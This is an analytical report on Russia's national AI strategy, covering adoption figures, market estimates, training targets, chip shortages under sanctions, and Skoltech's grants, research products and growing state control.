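About 43% of Russian organizations use AI, according to the government's National Center for AI Development and the state pollster VCIOM, as reported in www1.ru's *Более 40% организаций в России применяют ИИ*. They also report that the average level of use has doubled since 2021. HSE University reported that nearly one-third of companies used AI in 2023.

HSE's surveys of AI cannot confirm or refute the 43%. Rudnik and colleagues drew their sample mainly from organizations that had told the state statistics service they used AI. About 2,000 of the 2,300 completed questionnaires came from users, and the other 300 served as a comparison group. The 2024 survey covered users only. HSE's finding that 84% of financial organizations use AI to process text applies only to those that already use AI.

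The threshold for counting as a user is also low. HSE divides AI into five classes: image processing, sound processing, text processing, decision support, and making AI itself more efficient. Using one class is enough, and 45% of users used only one. A factory whose only AI is a camera system that spots defects therefore counts the same as a bank that runs AI in every department.

Adoption looks much smaller when measured by the number of workers using AI. Abashkin and Kovaleva counted 242,000 workers with AI skills at the end of 2024, less than 1% of staff in the surveyed organizations. Only 39,000 of them were AI specialists, and the rest used AI systematically in other jobs. The count probably misses employees who occasionally use a chatbot without telling anyone.

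The government's own readiness index, which measures how prepared industries are to introduce AI, stood at 3.5 out of 10, up only 0.3 since 2021, and just 7% of organizations had all the data they needed to use AI effectively. The passport required the index to cover at least 150 companies in ten industries, which would be a small sample for a national percentage, although later rounds may have been larger.

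The goal for 2030 therefore looks distant. Chernyshenko expected 95% of companies to adopt AI by then, according to Interfax's *Russia to spend over 5 bln rubles to support development of AI*. bne IntelliNews instead describes the 95% as the share of industries with a high level of adoption, which is a harder target. Researchers at ИСИЭЗ НИУ ВШЭ, the HSE statistics institute, write that only a relatively small share of enterprises use AI successfully. The researchers expect mass adoption by 2035.

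Estimates of the AI market vary even more. The revised Strategy's baseline for AI services is 12 billion rubles in 2022. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin put that year's "AI market" at almost 650 billion. Rudnik and colleagues found 32.4 billion in AI-related sales in 2023 among the organizations they surveyed, mostly services delivered with the help of AI. The three figures cover different things, so the target of 60 billion by 2030 means little unless officials keep to the original definition. The same caution applies to Chernyshenko's statement in May 2024, reported in TASS's *Economic effect from introducing AI to surpass $10.9 bln*, that AI had already brought the economy more than 1 trillion rubles.

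### Graduates and trust

Training is closer to plan. Rudnik and colleagues surveyed universities and counted 3,800 graduates of specialist AI programs in 2023. Growing steadily from 3,000 in 2022 to the target of 15,500 in 2030 means growth of 23% a year, which required about 3,700 graduates in 2023, so the first year was on course. Later years will be harder, because the same rate requires nearly 3,000 more graduates in 2030 than in 2029. Another 64,600 people graduated in 2023 from other programs that included an AI module. Counting them as specialists would bring the 2023 total to more than four times the 2030 target.

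The project paid for publicity campaigns to increase trust in AI. Its passport provided for one campaign a year, with a combined audience of at least 32 million people by 2024, and measured success by the number of campaigns and the size of that audience. Officials could meet both targets without increasing trust. Only repeated surveys with the same question can show whether trust is moving from 55% toward 80%.

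### Chips and computing power

The clearest failure is in hardware. The 2019 Strategy called for Russian microprocessors as good as their foreign equivalents by 2024. In September 2024, bne IntelliNews reported that Russian factories could make chips only at the 90-nanometer level and were looking into mass production at 65. These numbers label generations of manufacturing technology, and a smaller number means that more transistors fit on a chip and each uses less power. China was then aiming for less than 10 nanometers and the United States for 2. A Russian design made in a foreign factory might still have met the goal, but sanctions have made such orders difficult.

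The federal project never had the means to close this gap. Its hardware targets for 2024 were three "niche" computing systems and a shared facility where ten companies a year could develop and test equipment. In 2023, even after the 2022 sanctions, Russian products made up only 18.3% of what the organizations in HSE's survey spent on AI equipment. Foreign equipment was evidently still reaching Russian buyers, and Russia was far from technological sovereignty in hardware.

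The government aims to increase computing power tenfold by about 2030. Russia could meet that target with imported chips, if it can get them, so progress would not by itself show that the domestic industry had caught up.

### Sanctions, emigration and money

Export controls are the usual explanation for the shortfalls, and a good one for chips. In HSE's *Искусственный интеллект в России: технологии и рынки* ("Artificial intelligence in Russia: technologies and markets"), Gokhberg, Turovets and Vishnevsky (2025) also cite limits on international cooperation and technology transfer. Other problems they describe were not created by sanctions: demand comes mainly from big business, AI systems are expensive, and organizations in some industries have yet to master basic digital tools.

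Emigration has made the staff shortage worse. Many skilled specialists left after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and many technology firms moved employees abroad, according to bne IntelliNews. It is uncertain how many of them worked in AI. The digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, estimated in August 2023 that Russia was short of 500,000 to 700,000 IT specialists, but his estimate covers the whole IT sector, and rising demand can also cause a shortage.

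Capital is scarce too. *AI Regulation in Russia* (2025), by the consultancy Kesarev, reports a sharp drop in venture investment since February 2022. Sergey Golitsyn, head of AI at the technology firm T1, told Kommersant that more than 60% of organizations put less than 1% of their digital spending into AI, because projects take a long time to pay off. In HSE's survey, both users and non-users named high cost as the main barrier.

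The first and largest cut to the federal project came in 2020, so sanctions and emigration after 2022 cannot explain it. More money might not have solved every problem. Nikolai Legkodimov of the consultancy KPMG warned at the time that subsidies could slow AI development, because companies would get better at winning state funding instead of at AI.

The government has responded with both reassurance and practical measures. In September 2023 Mishustin said that Russian manufacturers had adapted to attempts to cut them off from new technology. Chernyshenko promised support and cheaper access to computing power for about 5,000 organizations, and called Russia's regulation among the most favorable in the world. Easier rules help companies test products but do not help them obtain processors.

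### How far behind is Russia?

Gokhberg and his co-authors count Russia among the few countries with their own foundations in AI, including large models. They name Sber's GigaChat for text and Kandinsky for images, and Yandex's YaLM. Having such models is an advantage over most countries, but it does not show how good they are. But Kesarev's analysts write that Russia, unlike the United States and China, does not present itself as a front-runner, and that the new federal project's indicators follow a logic of "catch-up development".

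The budget increase under discussion in November 2026 fits that description, since the authorities' priority is to get Russian industries to use Russian models. Measuring the gap in quality would require running the same tests under the same conditions on GigaChat, Yandex's models and the leading American and Chinese systems. Budgets, publication counts and adoption surveys don't show how large the gap is.

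## Where does Skoltech fit among the state-backed AI research centers?

Skoltech is one of six institutions that have twice won a federal grant for an AI research center, and it contributes more to the top AI conferences than any other Russian university. It has some influence over the technical research agenda, but it mostly works on priorities that ministries and industrial partners choose.

### From MIT partner to sanctioned university

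According to Skoltech, a group of scientists founded it in 2011 as an international, English-language graduate university. It belongs to the Skolkovo innovation center, which the Skolkovo Foundation manages. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was its partner from the start, and MIT professor Edward Crawley was its first president. Alexander Kuleshov succeeded him in 2016.

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, MIT sent notice that it was ending its program with Skoltech. MIT's president, L. Rafael Reif, had made the decision because of the invasion. MIT blamed the government rather than Skoltech, calling the step "a rejection of the actions of the Russian government in Ukraine", according to Times Higher Education's *MIT ends Skoltech partnership over Ukraine war* (2022). Skoltech said in *Statement concerning annulment of cooperation with MIT* (2022) that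 it regretted the break and that MIT had contributed significantly to what Skoltech had become. Nine joint research projects, begun in mid-2020, were still running, and Skoltech said each side would decide for itself whether to keep supporting them, according to Interfax's *MIT, Skoltech terminate cooperation over Ukrainian situation* (2022).

The United States sanctioned Skoltech on 2 August 2022 for operating in Russia's technology sector, according to the US Department of State's *Imposing Additional Costs on Russia for Its Continued War Against Ukraine* (2022). The department listed the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) the same day for working in the defense sector, a heavier charge, but it added that Skoltech had had close ties to defense companies for nearly a decade. Makers of missiles, tanks and combat aircraft had donated to Skoltech's endowment, and it had partnered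 with firms such as the tank maker Uralvagonzavod on materials for tanks and aircraft wings. The sanctions block any property Skoltech has in the United States and forbid Americans to supply it with money, goods or services without a license. Under separate export controls, American authorities also require a license to export any item their rules cover to Skoltech, and they normally refuse it, according to the Free Russia Foundation's *Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology*.

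Kuleshov (2022), in *President's address*, told staff the next day that Skoltech did no secret research for the military and that the West wanted to exhaust Russia's intellectual potential. That doesn't quite answer the charge, because partnerships and endowment gifts need not be secret. T-invariant's 2026 investigation, *From Boutique Research Institute to Science Strike Force*, quotes him as later calling the claims about defense contracts "entirely unfounded". Former procurement staff told the outlet that Skoltech did have agreements with Uralvagonzavod and the defense conglomerate Rostec, but that most were frameworks that led to nothing tangible. The partnerships probably existed formally but involved little actual work, though this doesn't settle the question of the endowment.

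Skoltech lost many of its researchers. T-invariant traced 358 who worked there in 2020–2021 and found that only 141 still had a Skoltech affiliation in 2026, while 121 had moved to foreign institutions. These figures cover every field, not just AI. The nonprofit Digital Economy reported that less than 1% of the staff of the first AI research centers left in 2022. Both may be right, since T-invariant's figures cover five years at a whole university and Digital Economy's covers one year at six well-funded centers.

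### How a center wins its grant

The economy ministry's first competition for AI research centers opened on 15 July 2021, with 5.4 billion rubles of state money. The government's Analytical Center ran it, and Skoltech's *Russian government announces competitive selection of AI research centers* (2021) gives the conditions. Applicants could choose from 14 areas, including medicine, farming, AI ethics and tools for checking AI systems. They had to aim for a product of "high technology maturity", either software alone or software with hardware. They also needed an industrial partner, which would choose the center's focus and pay for the relevant part of the research.

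Thirty-six organizations applied for grants to create AI centers and nine were shortlisted, according to Kamalova's *Six research centers in Russia will receive grants to create AI centers*. Sixteen experts under Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko chose six: Skoltech, HSE University, ITMO University in St. Petersburg, Innopolis University, MIPT and the Academy of Sciences' Ivannikov Institute for System Programming. Each could receive up to 1 billion rubles (then $14 million) through 2024, according to ICT.Moscow's *Six AI Research Centers in Russia Chosen for Grants of $14 Million* (2021). A working group under Chernyshenko then reviewed the centers' results and approved their plans for the following year, ITMO News reported.

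Officials expected 7 billion rubles in total, which implies about 1.6 billion from outside the state budget. By July 2023 the centers had attracted 2.5 billion in private money, which Economy Minister Reshetnikov took as proof that they were "economically viable", according to Skoltech (2023). This is only partial proof, because a center needed company contributions to qualify. The roughly 900 million rubles above the original plan are stronger evidence.

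### The second and third waves

In March 2023 officials proposed a second wave of six centers, each serving a single industry, and planned to bar the existing winners from applying. According to Digital Economy, they wanted the new centers to make up for the first ones' concentration on fundamental research alone. This complaint is odd, because the first competition had demanded mature products and let companies choose the focus. The planners were considering nine industries for the six places, and had not yet decided whether to take the best applicants or to guarantee particular industries a center.

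The six winners were announced on 27 December 2023. Novosibirsk State University's *NSU Receives Grant to Create "Smart City" Artificial Intelligence Center* names four of them: the university itself, the nuclear university MEPhI, St. Petersburg State University and Lobachevsky University in Nizhny Novgorod. The Novosibirsk center focuses on construction and city management, including sensor networks and digital models of building sites. The university reported in March 2024 that the center would get 632 million rubles from the federal budget and almost 350 million from partners, mainly Sber and the telecom company Rostelecom.

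The third wave, in June 2025, shifted back toward basic research. Nineteen applicants from ten regions competed, according to ITMO News, and the jury judged them against ten priorities that leading Russian scientists had set at a forecasting workshop in 2024. HSE's *AI Research Centre* lists seven winners, with Lomonosov Moscow State University joining all six first-wave institutions, which won again.

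| Wave | Centers | Topics | State money, rubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2021–2024 | Skoltech, HSE University, ITMO, Innopolis, MIPT, Ivannikov Institute | Strong, trustworthy and ethical AI, with applications such as carbon monitoring (Skoltech) and industrial design (ITMO) | 5.4 billion in all, up to 1 billion each |
| Second, 2023–2026 | Six, including Novosibirsk, MEPhI, St. Petersburg and Lobachevsky | Industry, cities, health care, transport, logistics | 632 million for Novosibirsk |
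| Third, 2025–2026 | The six first-wave winners and Moscow State University | Generative models, AI agents, safety and trust, mathematics of AI, elements of strong AI | 676 million each, 4.7 billion in all |

Among the third-wave centers, HSE works on making large models cheaper to train and adapt. ITMO wants to automate the building of multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents divide a job among themselves, and to test them in oil and gas, urban development, chemistry and medicine.

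In November 2025 Chernyshenko said that Russia had 13 AI research teams, according to TASS's *Russia selected 13 research teams as part of federal project*. Economy ministry slides from early 2026 show that these were six centers from the second wave and seven from the third. The first-wave grants had run out, but all six of their winners are counted because they won again. Chernyshenko also promised a fourth wave.

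The Analytical Center no longer runs the competition. SAPFIR (the Strategic Agency for Supporting and Shaping AI Developments), a project office inside the Skolkovo Foundation, coordinated the third wave. The foundation has long helped fund Skoltech and had representatives on its board, so the coordinator had a close tie to one of the applicants. There is no sign that this changed the result, since Skoltech had already won in 2021 under a different operator and received the same sum as everyone else. Still, an organization with no stake in any applicant would have been a better choice.

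### Carbon footprints

Skoltech's first-wave program was about helping companies and regions cut their carbon footprints. Skoltech (2021) planned three main applications under Evgeny Burnaev, who heads the center:

- models that combine satellite data with measurements from test sites to track how much greenhouse gas an area emits and absorbs
- a platform on which companies could manage environmental and social risks
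- a "self-learning" model of underground reservoirs, for working out how best to inject carbon dioxide for storage

Much of the underlying research was on physics-informed AI, which combines equations from physics with patterns learned from data. This helps where measurements are sparse, because the equations limit what the model can predict. The team also worked on compressing neural networks so that they need less computing power. Sber signed a co-financing agreement with Skoltech before the two bid jointly for the grant. Sber's head of AI, Maxim Eremenko, said that tools for environmental risk were among the center's priorities.

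One of the first products was software to estimate the carbon balance of forests. According to RUSSOFT, a Russian software association, it combined biochemical models of the carbon cycle with neural networks that analyze satellite data, and its developers planned to test it until the end of 2024. Skoltech reported that the center also ran a course on carbon footprints under an agreement with the Analytical Center.

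In 2023 Burnaev said that Skoltech would finish a prototype of the risk platform in 2024 and expected to start selling several services that year, including forecasts of emergencies and sea ice, and the reservoir model. Two years later the results were mixed. Skoltech (2025) describes an exhibition where the university presented a system that predicts wildfires five days ahead for every Russian region, and said the emergencies ministry was already using it. The ice service produced daily 72-hour forecasts for the Northern Sea Route, the shipping lane along Russia's Arctic coast, but Skoltech had not yet opened it to the public. Another product traced air pollution to its source by running a model of the wind in reverse.

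The reservoir model and the forest software were not among the seven exhibits. Skoltech did not say which exhibits the federal grant had paid for, although the ice and wildfire systems closely match Burnaev's list. These tools are useful, and at least the wildfire system has a real user. But they mostly help people cope with ice, fire and smog, and Skoltech gave no estimate of how much carbon anyone had saved with them.

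### Engineering AI and what it costs

The third-wave program, "Engineering Artificial Intelligence," has a new subject. It applies generative models and teams of AI agents to problems in science and engineering, according to Skoltech's *Generative design* (2025). Its main product is to be MAS AI, a library of agents that an AI system manages. One agent might look up data, another produce a technical drawing and a third check it. An engineer would set the goals and limits, and the system would generate a design.

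Skoltech's 2025 plans for MAS AI included the basic architecture, a trial of automatic code correction with an industrial partner, a new computing cluster and research on reducing hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. A prototype that generates and checks drawings was due in 2026, and pilots in the oil and gas industry were due to end that year. Skoltech estimated that MAS AI could cut software testing time by up to 50% and design costs by up to 30%. These estimates are closer to targets than to findings because Skoltech made them before the prototype existed.

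The competition's priorities include "elements of strong AI", but little of Skoltech's plan is about building a machine that could adapt to any task as a person does. ITMO is more ambitious and hopes that many interacting agents will together show properties of strong AI, such as versatility and self-improvement. Skoltech mainly plans to use agents to automate engineering work.

The grant is 300.963 million rubles for 2025 and 375.338 million for 2026, a total of 676.301 million. Partners must supply at least 30% of the budget each year. If that means 30% of the whole budget, including the grant, they must contribute at least 290 million or so, bringing the minimum total to about 966 million (676.3 ÷ 0.7). If it means 30% of the grant, they must contribute at least 203 million or so.

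ITMO's partners, including Sber and the oil company Tatneft, are adding 340 million rubles to a grant the same size as Skoltech's. Their contribution is a third of ITMO's total of just over 1 billion, and about 50 million more than the minimum Skoltech's partners must contribute on the first reading. Skoltech's partners may also be paying more than they have to. Even so, 966 million rubles is only about $12 million for two years, while Sber alone puts about $1 billion a year into AI. A center can build specialized tools and publish good research with that budget, but it can't compete with the largest companies in training general models.

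Skoltech stands out in publishing. Its researchers account for about 20% of Russia's contribution to ten leading AI conferences in 2020–2025, according to an HSE study cited by Skoltech (2026), and its contribution is more than 27% above the next Russian university's. In 2021 Kuleshov put Skoltech's share of such papers at nearly 40%. Other universities may have caught up, or the two figures may have been counted differently, since a paper with authors from three universities can count once for each or be split between them.

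Keeping this up will be difficult. According to the economy ministry's slides, most top conferences restrict Russian scientists, computing power is short, and chips are hard to import. The slides also list two domestic proposals as obstacles: compulsory certification of every AI model and a 70-day approval process for foreigners who take part in Russian AI research.

### Research on reliable AI

Skoltech's largest known AI safety project gets its funding from outside the federal project. In March 2025 Professor Ivan Tyukin won 108 million rubles from the Russian Science Foundation, a state research funder, to set up a Laboratory for Reliable, Adaptable, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, according to Skoltech (2025). The award is about a sixth of the third-wave grant. AIRI, an AI research institute, is the industrial partner.

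The laboratory has three aims. The first is to make AI systems resistant to disturbances in the data and in the model itself. An image classifier, for example, should not change its answer because someone has altered a few pixels. The second is to make output explainable and factually accurate, especially from language models. The third is to let systems adapt to new conditions without expensive retraining. Tyukin wants the methods to rest on rigorous theory, so that people can use AI in medicine, law and security. This work would make AI systems safer by making them less likely to fail by accident, but the published aims do not mention systems that deceive their users or resist human control.

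Other researchers at the AI Center have built a detector for AI-written text. A language model represents a text as a cloud of points in a many-dimensional space. The cloud's "intrinsic dimension" is roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe its shape. Skoltech reports that this number is consistently higher for human writing than for machine writing, across languages and models, and that the method still works on reworded text. The announcement gives no error rates, which would matter greatly to a university checking student papers.

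### Shaping policy or carrying it out?

Skoltech's best claim to influence is its foresight work. In autumn 2025 it hosted an international session, described by Skoltech (2025), where researchers and companies drew up one-year plans for tests, pilot projects and computing needs. One group wanted mandatory human oversight wherever an AI system takes a risky step. The economy ministry's slides cite a presidential instruction of January 2026 on using the foresight findings. But the same slides list 21 sessions with 270 scientists, and the one at Skoltech was coordinated by SAPFIR and followed the ministry's method. Putin's request in November 2026 for limits on what AI agents may do without human control is poor evidence of Skoltech's influence, because the idea was by then common around the world.

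Three Skoltech scientists also sit on the AI Alliance's science council. Skoltech's new president, the chemist Yulia Gorbunova, told Kommersant in October 2026 that she was one of 24 members of the Academy of Sciences who wrote rules for using AI in scientific papers. Those rules are chemists' guidance for other researchers and have little to do with the Strategy.

The evidence that Skoltech mainly carries out policy is much stronger. The state set the priorities for the competitions, industrial partners chose the focus of the first-wave research, and Skoltech moved from carbon to AI agents as the official agenda changed. State control has also increased. In April 2026 Igor Shuvalov, head of the state development corporation VEB.RF, became chairman of Skoltech's board and said that the university would "integrate more closely into the national agenda of achieving technological leadership",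 according to Skoltech (2026). Gorbunova became president at the same meeting.

T-invariant makes the plausible forecast that the new management will bring in defense work, because Skoltech will need a new justification for its unusually generous funding. In July 2026, Skoltech reported 81 contracts in progress and rapid growth in its work with Russian corporations and government agencies, but it did not name the customers (Skoltech, 2026).
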